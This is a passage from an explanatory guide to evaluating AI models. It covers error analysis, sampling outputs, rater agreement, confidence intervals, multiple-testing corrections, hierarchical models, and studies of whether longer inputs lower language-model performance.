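So distractors do seem to cause some errors, even though BiDAF usually answers correctly despite them. But the test doesn't control for the effect of deletion itself. Deleting a model's wrong answer forces it to choose another, which may often be right whatever caused the first mistake. A better test would also delete wrong answers of a different type from the right one, such as a date given in reply to a "who" question. If that corrected about half of those errors too, the resemblance between the right and wrong answers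 would not explain much.

### One category, several definitions

People who read the same errors may also sort them differently. The paper that introduced BiDAF reports on 50 of the model's errors, sorted by hand. One category was imprecise answer boundaries, where the model finds roughly the right words but includes too many or too few. Wu and colleagues asked participants to read the paper's description of this category and write a rule to find all such errors.

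Participants' versions of the category covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors, even though the category sounds simple and participants were very confident that they had reproduced it, rating their own versions 4.8 out of 5 on average. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two tokens at each end, which covered 22.1% of the errors. The participant whose version covered 13.8% instead required a high overlap between the words in the two answers.

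Both definitions are defensible, but they could lead to different decisions. A developer who thinks 45% of errors are boundary problems might work on those first, while one who thinks the figure is 14% might start elsewhere. High confidence did not mean that participants agreed. They were much less confident in their definitions of another category, errors that involve several sentences, and rated their confidence there at 2.8 out of 5.

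Writing the rule down lets other people see the disagreement that a label such as "boundary error" hides, but it doesn't show which definition is best.

### Guessing a weakness from 20 photographs

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people can work out a model's weaknesses from a small set of examples. They recruited 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model's task was to detect objects in photographs, and the study used five kinds of object, including aeroplanes, giraffes and broccoli.

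Each participant saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, with the model's errors marked. For each set, they described a kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly. A third of the sets contained random errors. The rest came from Domino and PlaneSpot, two of the automatic search tools covered earlier. Three people saw each of the 60 sets, so the study produced 180 descriptions.

The researchers then checked 136 of these descriptions, those for which they found enough matching photographs. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was more than 20 points lower than on typical photographs of the same object.

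Reading a random handful of errors often misled people, and only 35% of the descriptions they wrote were correct. With a search tool, the share was 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino, but only Domino's improvement over random errors was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fitted the examples well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. When participants said that their description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a set from a search tool, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those sets. As in the earlier example about refunds, a search can return a category's failures without its successes.

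Participants often disagreed, too. All three people gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 sets from the search tools, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. All three descriptions differed for 30% of the sets.

The study has several limits:

- The participants were students looking at everyday photographs. A doctor reading X-rays might notice patterns that a student would miss.
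- Each check used only 15 to 40 photographs. If the model's true accuracy on them was 70%, the standard error would be between 7 and 12 points, so some descriptions near the 20-point threshold probably got the wrong verdict.
- A description that identified a real gap of 15 points counted as wrong.
- Participants had to give one description for every set. Someone reading random errors at work could describe several weaknesses, or decide that there was no pattern.

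The last of these may make reading random errors look worse than it is. The ranking of the three methods is more reliable, because it stayed the same at every threshold the researchers tried.

It is hard to know how well these results carry over to language models. A photograph takes seconds to understand, while an agent's transcript may take hours. Ansari and colleagues also needed physicists from the right subfields to judge the answers. Experts would probably form better hypotheses than the students did, but long technical outputs also give readers more chances to make mistakes, as the faulty expert solutions in TheoPhysEval show.

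### Choosing what to read

Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues found that only five of 71 papers presenting a text-generating system at three conferences between 2010 and 2020 included an error analysis (*Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, 2021). They recommend choosing the sample to suit the purpose. Random samples give the least biased picture of a model's performance, while samples of hard or low-scoring items are more efficient for finding errors.

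Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) used the second kind of sample in *KMMMU*, a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images. They compared two versions of the model Qwen3-VL 32B. The version that reasons at length before answering scored 50% on maths and statistics, against 44% for the ordinary version. The researchers then read 25 questions from that subject that the ordinary version got right and the reasoning version got wrong. In 18 of them, the reasoning version stopped before giving a complete final answer, often after developing a plausible solution.

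That is a good lead for a developer, since unfinished answers may be easier to fix than bad reasoning. But the researchers chose questions that the other version had solved, which probably left out many of the hardest ones. The figure of 18 out of 25, or 72%, is therefore not the share of all maths errors that are unfinished answers.

Evaluators can estimate an overall rate from a targeted sample if they know how the sample was drawn. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading extra examples from rare but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. Suppose someone reads 50 randomly chosen crisis conversations and 50 randomly chosen ordinary ones, and finds ten failures in the first group and two in the second. The failure rate in the sample is 12%, but weighting each group's rate by its share of all conversations gives an overall estimate of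 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.8%.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading both passes and failures. Some successes deserve particular attention, such as those where an agent finishes a hard task in suspiciously few steps and may have found a shortcut. To learn whether a property matters, a reader can pair each failure with a success on a similar item and compare how often the property appears in the failures and in the successes.

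Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend having several people read the outputs in random order, without knowing which system produced each one. They also suggest listing the expected errors beforehand, because readers tend to overlook kinds of errors they aren't looking for. When checking answer keys, reviewers would be safer solving each question before seeing the model's answer, since a fluent but wrong derivation could sway them.

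Readers should label at least some of the same outputs separately, so that they can measure how well they agree. The plain percentage of agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two readers each label 10 of 100 outputs as refusals and agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds high, but if they had handed out their labels at random they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

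kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement. The two readers agree on only five of the 15 outputs that either of them called a refusal, so they need a clearer definition before anyone counts refusals.

A pattern that survives this process is still a hypothesis, and scores can help test it. Lee and colleagues also read cases in which the reasoning version of Qwen succeeded and the ordinary one failed. Many of these questions asked for several answers at once, and the ordinary version tended to leave some out. If that pattern was general, reasoning should help more on such questions across the benchmark. The researchers broke down the scores by question type and found large gains from reasoning on questions with multiple correct answers and on open-ended ones.

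## Is a subgroup difference real or due to chance?

A large gap between question types, like those Lee and colleagues found, may still be due to chance, because a different set of questions of the same types would have given somewhat different scores. Evaluators can estimate how much scores vary from one set of questions to another, and so how large a gap has to be before chance becomes a poor explanation.

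### The precision of a score

If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the typical chance error in its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. The table shows the results for a model that scores 80%.

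| Items | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 80% ± 2.5 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 80% ± 5.5 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 80% ± 11.1 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so a benchmark with enough items to measure overall accuracy precisely may have too few to do the same for each subgroup. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score.

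The formula is unreliable for small samples. If a model gets all 20 items in a subgroup right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the true accuracy is certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that the usual error bars tend to be much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and most subgroups are smaller than that.

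### Related items and repeated answers

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34.

Subgroup scores are especially vulnerable to chance variation because items on a narrow topic often come from only a few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each maths problem into a template with many variants. Across repeated samples of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each sample had ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were no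 wider in the second case, so they contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

Survey statisticians describe this loss of precision with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per source, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a source, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, so 100 problems from ten templates are about as informative as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 13 independent problems.

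Statistical software can adjust for related items, but only if they come from enough sources. Qiu also drew 40 coding tasks from a single software repository and estimated the uncertainty by resampling repositories. The intervals never contained the correct score, because there was only one repository to resample. Widening the ordinary intervals with a value of ρ from other models' earlier results made them contain the correct score about 95% of the time.

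Repeated runs cause a similar problem. Suppose a model answers each of 50 questions 20 times, and its chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a margin of error of ±3.1 points. The correct margin is ±8.4 points, which evaluators can get by averaging the answers to each question and calculating the standard error from the 50 averages. Repetition helps, because running each question only once would give ±13.9 points, but even unlimited runs could not reduce the margin below ±8.0.

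Those margins describe how well the score would generalize to other questions of the same kind. If the evaluator cares only about these 50 questions, the margin is ±2.5 points, because the only uncertainty left comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and accuracy across all similar questions generalized accuracy. Someone who says a model is bad at law nearly always means its generalized accuracy.

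### Testing the gap itself

When two subgroups contain different, unrelated items, the standard error of the gap between them is

standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. (Paired analysis is more precise when the same items appear on both sides.) Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute. Suppose a model scores 80% on one subgroup and 76% on another, with 1,000 items in each. The intervals overlap, since they run from 77.5% to 82.5% and from 73.4% to 78.6%. But the gap is 4.0 ± 3.6 points, which excludes zero.

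People also make the opposite mistake of testing for an effect in each subgroup separately, finding it significant in only one, and concluding that the subgroups differ. The Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group (EBCTCG) illustrates this with an imaginary trial that divides patients by whether they were born on an even or odd date.

| Birthday | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment | Significant benefit? |
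| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even date | 18 of 500 | 22 of 500 | No |
| Odd date | 22 of 500 | 38 of 500 | Yes |
| All patients | 40 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 | Yes |

Chance could easily explain why the treatment appears to work only for people born on odd dates. The benefit is 3.2 percentage points for them and 0.8 for people born on even dates, a difference of 2.4 points with a standard error of 1.9. EBCTCG says that chance alone would produce a contrast this extreme about one time in eight. If the test counts differences in either direction, the probability is about one in five.

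An interaction test checks whether an effect differs between subgroups. AI evaluators need one when, for example, a new prompt leads to a statistically significant improvement in a model's answers in English but not in Spanish. That result alone doesn't show that the prompt works better in English, especially if the benchmark has fewer Spanish questions.

A test also needs enough data to detect a real gap. Its power is the probability that it will detect a real gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. To reach 80%, the true gap has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured gap. A measured gap counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, and the true gap has to be another 0.84 above that for 80% of samples to reach significance.

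For example, suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on 950 items and lower on a subgroup of 50. The test has 80% power only if the gap is at least about 20 points. Detecting a five-point gap with the same power would take about 600 items in the subgroup, even if the comparison group were large enough to make its sampling error negligible. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends power analysis for judging whether a benchmark has enough items. Evaluators planning a breakdown should do that calculation for the smallest subgroup that matters.

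### What a search for the worst subgroup will find

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 subgroups, with 50 independent items in each. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If a model's true accuracy is 80% on all 20 subgroups and each score has a standard error of 5.7 points, the lowest score will typically be about 1.87 standard errors below the true accuracy, or 80 − 1.87 × 5.7 = 69%. In nearly half of such evaluations, the worst subgroup will score 68% or less. The best will probably score around 90%, so a bar chart would show a spread of about 20 points even though the model is equally accurate on every subgroup.

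Overlapping subgroups make the tests dependent, which changes the 64% figure, but 20 tests still produce one false alarm on average. The count also has to include unreported comparisons. An evaluator who tries four cut-points for "long" with each of three metrics has made 12 comparisons, even if only one appears in the report.

If the evaluator then tests the worst subgroup on 50 new items, its score will average 80%, because the bad luck that put it at the bottom won't usually repeat. When the weakness is partly real, only part of the gap disappears. This may be one reason the gap Repantis and colleagues found for long chains of lookups shrank on held-out data.

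Selecting only significant results exaggerates effects too. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of people prefer B. A study of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of finding a significant preference. A result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) choose B, so every such result overstates the true preference. Significant results from a study of 100 people exaggerate it much less.

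### Star signs and other lessons from clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with these problems for decades. ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, tested aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. In the first five weeks, 804 people given aspirin died from heart attacks or other vascular causes, compared with 1,016 given a placebo. The researchers also divided the patients by star sign. Among people born under Gemini or Libra, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with placebo, so aspirin appeared slightly harmful. The investigators included this result as a warning about subgroup analysis.

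An interaction test alone would not have prevented the mistake. The contrast between Gemini or Libra and the other signs has an uncorrected p-value below 0.01. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, and the result is no longer significant after correcting for all 66.

EBCTCG also describes ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. The drug's benefit was statistically significant only among people born under Leo when researchers counted deaths in the first two days, and only among those born under Scorpio when they counted deaths over about a week. A real difference between groups of patients should be more stable when the counting period changes.

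Few people would believe the result about Gemini and Libra, but a chance result about age or tumour type could look plausible. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) examined 379 large cancer trials that reported subgroup analyses, which together tested 4,148 subgroup effects. Only one trial corrected for the number of tests, and only 17% reported interaction tests. Of the 101 claims in the trial reports that a treatment worked differently in different subgroups, the researchers rated seven as moderately credible and none as highly credible on a standard scale.

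Some of these claims led to new trials. ARTIST compared chemotherapy with and without radiotherapy after stomach cancer surgery. It found no overall difference, but adding radiotherapy seemed to help patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. ARTIST 2 then tested this in such patients and found no difference.

Follow-ups like this are rare. Of 117 subgroup claims in the abstracts of 64 randomised trials, only 46 were supported by a significant interaction test. Researchers had tried to confirm only five of those 46, and they failed each time. Five attempts are too few to establish a failure rate. If 45% of such claims were confirmable, there would still be a 5% chance of all five failing. The lack of attempts is the bigger problem, and AI evaluators have less excuse for it because writing 200 new questions takes much less work than recruiting thousands of patients.

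### Fixing hypotheses and correcting for many tests

One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a time-stamped plan before they see the data. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists what a plan can include, such as the hypothesis, the metric, the cut-points for continuous factors, the rules for excluding items and the sample size. Fixing the sample size prevents researchers from continuing to collect data until they get the result they want. They can still change the plan if they report the change and the reason for it.

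The main limitation of preregistration is that it can't cover ideas that come from looking at the data. For these, van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest a preregistered test on new data. AI evaluators also often work with public benchmarks whose results they have already seen, so a plan written afterwards offers little protection. Preregistered tests still need correction for multiple testing, because 20 planned tests produce as many false alarms as 20 unplanned ones, although readers at least know how many tests there were.

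The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but a gap then has to exceed 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the 50-item subgroup with a true gap of 20 points, power falls from about 80% to 43%.

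The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. With m tests and a 5% limit, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k / m.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and report that result and all those before it.

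Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure flags all four. Bonferroni would flag only the first. The adjustment in Slice Finder, the search tool covered earlier, is also meant to limit false discoveries.

Counting the tests honestly is harder than doing these calculations, which take little effort once an evaluator has a score for each item. For example, the Python library *evalci* (2026) uses only decades-old methods to handle related items, paired comparisons and corrections for multiple tests.

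### Keeping data aside

Held-out data reduce the need to correct for multiple comparisons. If evaluators search the other items and form one hypothesis, they need only one test on the held-out data, however many subgroups they searched. The separate data matter because *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* (2017) reports that no significance test is considered reliable for a subgroup effect that researchers identified after seeing the data.

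Splitting the data in half makes estimates less precise. A subgroup of 50 items leaves 25 for testing, which widens the margin of error at 80% accuracy from ±11 to ±16 percentage points. The held-out data also stop providing an independent check if evaluators keep revising their hypotheses and retesting them on the same items, because the evaluators are then searching those data for differences too.

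The split has to keep related items together. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates separately within each difficulty level, so no template appeared in both parts. But the easier and harder templates came from the same original questions, so almost all the original questions in one part also appeared in the other, and Qiu had to redo the split. An evaluator who makes the same mistake could "confirm" a weakness that concerns only a few questions.

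### Pulling small subgroups toward the average

A hierarchical model estimates all the subgroups together. It treats their true scores as varying around a common average and pulls each observed score toward that average, most strongly when the subgroup is small. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. In a simple version,

estimate = overall score + B × (subgroup score − overall score)

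B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where SE is the subgroup's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the subgroups' true scores.

Suppose the overall score is 80%, and 20 subgroups of 50 items have observed scores with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so τ, the standard deviation of the true subgroup scores, is roughly √(7.5² − 5.7²), or about 5 points. The worst subgroup scored 68%, which is 12 points below the overall score. The weight on that gap is B = 25 / (25 + 32) = 0.44, so the subgroup's estimated score is 80 − 0.44 × 12 = 74.7%. This adjustment attributes a little over half of the gap to chance.

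If the same 68% had come from 500 items, B would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 69.4%. If the 20 scores had varied by only 5.7 points, the amount expected from chance alone, τ would be zero and every subgroup's estimate would be 80%.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for building such models, which can represent several levels at once, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects. They recommend it especially for agent evaluations, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and a subgroup may have fewer than 20 results. They also argue that evaluators don't need a separate correction for multiple tests, because the model estimates everything together and pulls extreme scores toward the average.

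That argument depends on the assumption, made by a simple hierarchical model, that nothing known in advance sets one subgroup apart from the others. If 19 subgroups are in widely spoken languages and one is in a language that barely appears in the AI model's training data, pulling that subgroup's estimate toward the rest makes little sense. With the numbers above, a subgroup of 50 items whose observed score of 60% is also its true score would get an estimate of about 71%, which hides more than half of its shortfall. Evaluators can reduce the problem by adding what they know to the hierarchical model, such as how much training text each language has.

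Users of HiBayES also have to choose a prior, a statement of which values they consider plausible before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that this gives researchers another choice that can affect the result, but they argue that the choice is explicit, so others can criticise it. Priors matter most in small samples, where these models are also most useful, so it is worth checking whether a different reasonable prior changes the conclusion.

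With plenty of data, pooling changes little. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was right on about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items, and HiBayES gave almost the same figures. The HiBayES overall estimate was midway between the two domains, whereas the average over all items was about 78%. These overall figures differ mostly because HiBayES weights the domains equally, while the ordinary average weights them by their number of items, though Luettgau and colleagues call the ordinary average an overestimate.

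Keller and colleagues recommend similar methods, generalized linear mixed models, and tried them on 22 language models. According to NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of their work, these methods gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but rely on more assumptions. They can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. They were less consistent on repeated attempts at the same question in the logic set. Results varied more from question to question in the table set, so someone investigating those problems should probably start by reading the hardest ones.

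### Missed failures and false alarms

Supporters of strict correction point to the cancer trials, where loose testing produced many claims that deserved little trust. A false alarm about an AI model can waste weeks of a developer's time, unfairly damage a product's reputation, or distract from a real problem.

The argument against strict correction for multiple comparisons is that it can fail the people disaggregated evaluation should protect most. It is most likely to hide failures in rare subgroups, because they have the least data. If a medical model is 20 points less accurate for patients with an uncommon condition, reporting "no significant differences after correction" could harm them. Strict correction also gives evaluators a reason to test fewer subgroups, since each extra test makes it harder for the other differences to reach significance.

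Both sides are right about the risks, and collecting more data can often address both concerns. Suppose one of 20 subgroups has a true gap of 20 points and the others have none, with 50 items in each. Uncorrected tests detect the real gap about 80% of the time but also raise about one false alarm on average. The Bonferroni correction reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but the tests then detect the real gap only 43% of the time.

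Now suppose the evaluator treats the uncorrected results as leads and tests each flagged subgroup on 200 new items. If the real failure passed the first test, it will almost always pass the second, so the evaluator still finds it about 80% of the time. The chance that a false alarm passes both tests is about 5%, the same as with Bonferroni. The second test requires about 350 extra items on average.

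When evaluators can't get more data, because the condition is rare or each task is too expensive, they have to decide whether a false alarm or a missed difference would be worse. A developer deciding which outputs to read next can tolerate many false alarms, but someone publishing a claim that a competitor's model fails in Swahili needs stronger evidence. Medical guidelines sometimes use a middle category. The procedure in *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines* (2025) classifies an interaction as sure if the p-value is below 0.05 and as plausible if it is between 0.05 and 0.15. AI evaluators could do the same, and report every subgroup's score, interval and item count whether or not the gap was significant.

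### No significant gap is not the same as no gap

Suppose a model scores 80% on 950 items and 76% on a subgroup of 50. The gap is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of ±12 points, so it isn't statistically significant. But the subgroup's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points higher to 16 points lower, so the data are consistent with both equal performance and a serious failure.

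To show that performance is nearly equal, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a gap would be harmless, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. This takes a lot of data. With a margin of five points and no true gap, the subgroup would need about 670 items for an 80% chance of meeting this standard, even with a very large comparison group.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest a different rule for comparing two models, which is to treat their performance as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. This is unsafe when a small sample makes one interval wide. In the example above, the subgroup's interval (64% to 88%) contains the interval for the 950 items (77.5% to 82.5%), so performance on the two sets would count as equivalent, although the model could be 16 points worse on the subgroup. With even fewer items in the subgroup,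 its interval would be wider and the rule would be even easier to satisfy.

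## Does input length itself lower performance?

A performance gap that is too large to be chance still needs an explanation. Input length is a good test case because researchers have studied it with plain breakdowns, controlled comparisons and statistical adjustment, and the results look quite different. People can also act on what they learn, since they can often shorten the input.

### Breakdowns by length

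CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from an accompanying text (the context), such as the laws of an invented country. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every requirement on an expert's checklist, 16.6 on average. Ten leading models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. For most models, the solve rate fell from about 25–35% on contexts of up to 4,000 tokens to 5–10% on contexts above 32,000 tokens.

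*PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no such consistent pattern. It tested 16 models, all now old, on the records of 300 psychiatric patients in China. With longer inputs, the models scored higher at telling apart disorders that doctors often confuse, but lower at recommending medication. On the main diagnosis, models limited to about 8,000 tokens did steadily worse as records got longer. Models that could accept at least 32,000 tokens did worse until records reached around 6,000 words, then improved.

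The same study also included questions about patients' long-term records. With longer records, models that could accept at least 32,000 tokens generally scored higher on written answers and lower on multiple-choice questions. The difference in metrics may explain part of this contrast, because multiple-choice scores measure accuracy, while most of the scores for written answers measure similarity to a reference answer.

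### What else changes with length

Longer psychiatric records contain more information, which should help a model. But they also tend to describe patients with longer and more complicated histories, who are harder to treat. Wang and colleagues use both points to explain their mixed results. They add that most medication inputs had lengths between 2,500 and 3,500, so the trends for different tasks cover different ranges.

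In CL-bench, the kind of task varies with input length. In the hardest category, models must work out laws from data or reason within simulated environments. Its inputs average 16,700 tokens, compared with 10,400 for the whole benchmark. Models solved about 12% of the tasks in this category and 17% to 19% in the other three.

This difference is too small to explain the whole decline. Even if every short task came from the easiest category and every long one from the hardest, the categories would account for a gap of only about seven points, but most models fell by at least 15. Narrower categories could explain more of the decline. For example, all ten models solved over 29% of tasks about laws and regulations, while most solved under 15% of those about mathematical systems.

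The checklists could matter too. Suppose a model meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve 60% of tasks with ten requirements but only 36% of tasks with 20. If longer contexts come with longer checklists, the solve rate will fall even if the model meets each requirement just as often.

*PsychBench* also suggests that the position of the answer affects performance. On multiple-choice questions about long-term records, most groups of models with larger input limits did worst when the answer lay 20% to 40% of the way through the record. Two records of the same length can therefore differ in difficulty depending on where the relevant entry appears.

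One remedy is to compare items of similar length. *ProgramDistill* (2026) did this for nine models on coding tasks that require a series of repairs, where later repairs depend on earlier ones. Deeper tasks generally had longer prompts and lower scores, but scores also tended to fall with depth among runs with similar prompt lengths. In addition, most of the growth in prompt length occurred by a depth of four, and scores kept falling beyond that. Length alone therefore cannot explain the decline.

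Controlling for input length is awkward with agents, because failure can make the input longer. An agent whose first fix doesn't work may try several others, and each attempt adds text to its history. Its long prompts are then partly a result of the failure that the evaluator is trying to explain. The agent's failures don't affect the length of a document that a user supplies.

### Padding the same problems

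A paired design, which runs the same item in two versions, avoids most of these confounders. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the information needed to solve a short problem and the question, without changing the problem itself.

They used four kinds of problem:

- adding up three of 50 listed variables
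- school maths problems from GSM8K
- multiple-choice questions from MMLU
- programming problems from HumanEval

The first kind of padding was a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. The second was whitespace, which carries almost no information. The third was masked so that a model could not use it, which meant it affected only the distance between the information and the question.

The table shows results for two small open-weight models with 30,000 tokens of padding. The last column comes from a separate test with the essays, in which the model had to recite the information and the question word for word. All changes are in percentage points.

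| Model and task | Score without padding | Essays | Whitespace | Masked tokens | Exact recitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −10.8 |
| Mistral 7B, sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −1.0 |
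| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −10.7 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −28.9 |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | +9.5 |

Both models did worse on every task with every kind of padding. The size of each drop is less certain, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once. Mistral's GSM8K score without any padding was 70.6% in the essay experiment but 64.5% in the masking experiment, so differences of a few points mean little. (The first column comes from the essay experiment, and the changes in the other columns use each experiment's own starting score.)

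The researchers also moved the whitespace to the start of the input, so that the information always came right before the question. At 30,000 tokens, performance still dropped by 7 to 20 points for Llama and 8 to 17 for Mistral, so greater distance between the information and the question can't be the only cause.

With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, the scores of three larger commercial models generally fell much less. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU, and it got every sum right at every length. Gemini 2.0 also got every sum right. It lost 3.9 points on MMLU but gained 6.2 on GSM8K. On HumanEval it lost 1.8 points, compared with 11.0 at only 7,500 tokens of whitespace, which shows how noisy these figures are.

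Claude lost 6.0 points on GSM8K and 67.6 on MMLU. The MMLU result left it at 14.6%, well below the 25% that guessing among four options would give. Ordinary mistakes are therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole drop, and some replies may not have named an option at all. (The published rows for Claude on sums and HumanEval are identical, which is probably a copying error, so neither is reliable.)

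These models are all at least a year and a half old. The results show that padding alone can lower performance, but not how much it affects current models.

### Can the model still find the problem?

Du and colleagues used the recitation test to check whether accuracy fell because the models had lost track of the problem. The best evidence against this comes from Mistral on the sums and Llama on MMLU. Mistral recited the variables almost as reliably with padding as without it, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%. Llama's recitation didn't change, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 points.

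Other results are weaker evidence that length itself lowers performance. Llama's recitation score on GSM8K fell by 10.1 points and its accuracy by 12.3, so lost information could account for most of the drop. On MMLU, Mistral's recitation score fell more than its accuracy. However, a single wrong character counts as a failed recitation, and a model can often solve a problem that it misquotes slightly.

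A more basic limitation is that the recitation and the solving happened in separate runs. A model that can recite the information when asked may still fail to use it when solving the problem directly. The researchers' proposed fix suggests that this happens. They had Mistral copy out the relevant text, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only that text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original input, its GSM8K accuracy was 66.7% with this method and 35.5% without it. The researchers did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite from long inputs.

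### Length or competition?

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) challenges the masking experiment. It tested five small open models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on looking up a value in a list. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, but leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Masking itself can evidently reduce accuracy, so it is a poor way to isolate the effect of length.

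Some of the earlier results fit this criticism. Llama's HumanEval score fell 50.0 points with masked tokens and 31.7 with visible whitespace, although masking should have lowered it less.

The study also compared neutral filler with statements in the same format as the answer. It measured the share of the models' attention that went to the relevant text, where attention is the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input affects the next step. This share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how badly the models predicted the answer, while length explained only 2% to 8%. These figures may understate the effect of length, because a longer input could worsen predictions by reducing attention to the relevant text. The result for visible filler is stronger evidence that length alone doesn't lower accuracy, since accuracy didn't fall when the input got longer.

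Masking's side effects can't explain the drops in performance with visible whitespace, though. The two studies used different models, and looking up a value is easier than solving a maths problem with it. Thousands of spaces in a row are also an unusual input, so a model might do badly because the text is strange rather than long. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant context while keeping the evidence the same, and reported a decline similar to the one Du and colleagues found.

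### Longer inputs, shorter reasoning

Newer models often write long reasoning before they answer, and irrelevant text in the input can shorten this reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before each problem. They used 400 olympiad-level maths problems from IMOAnswerBench and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

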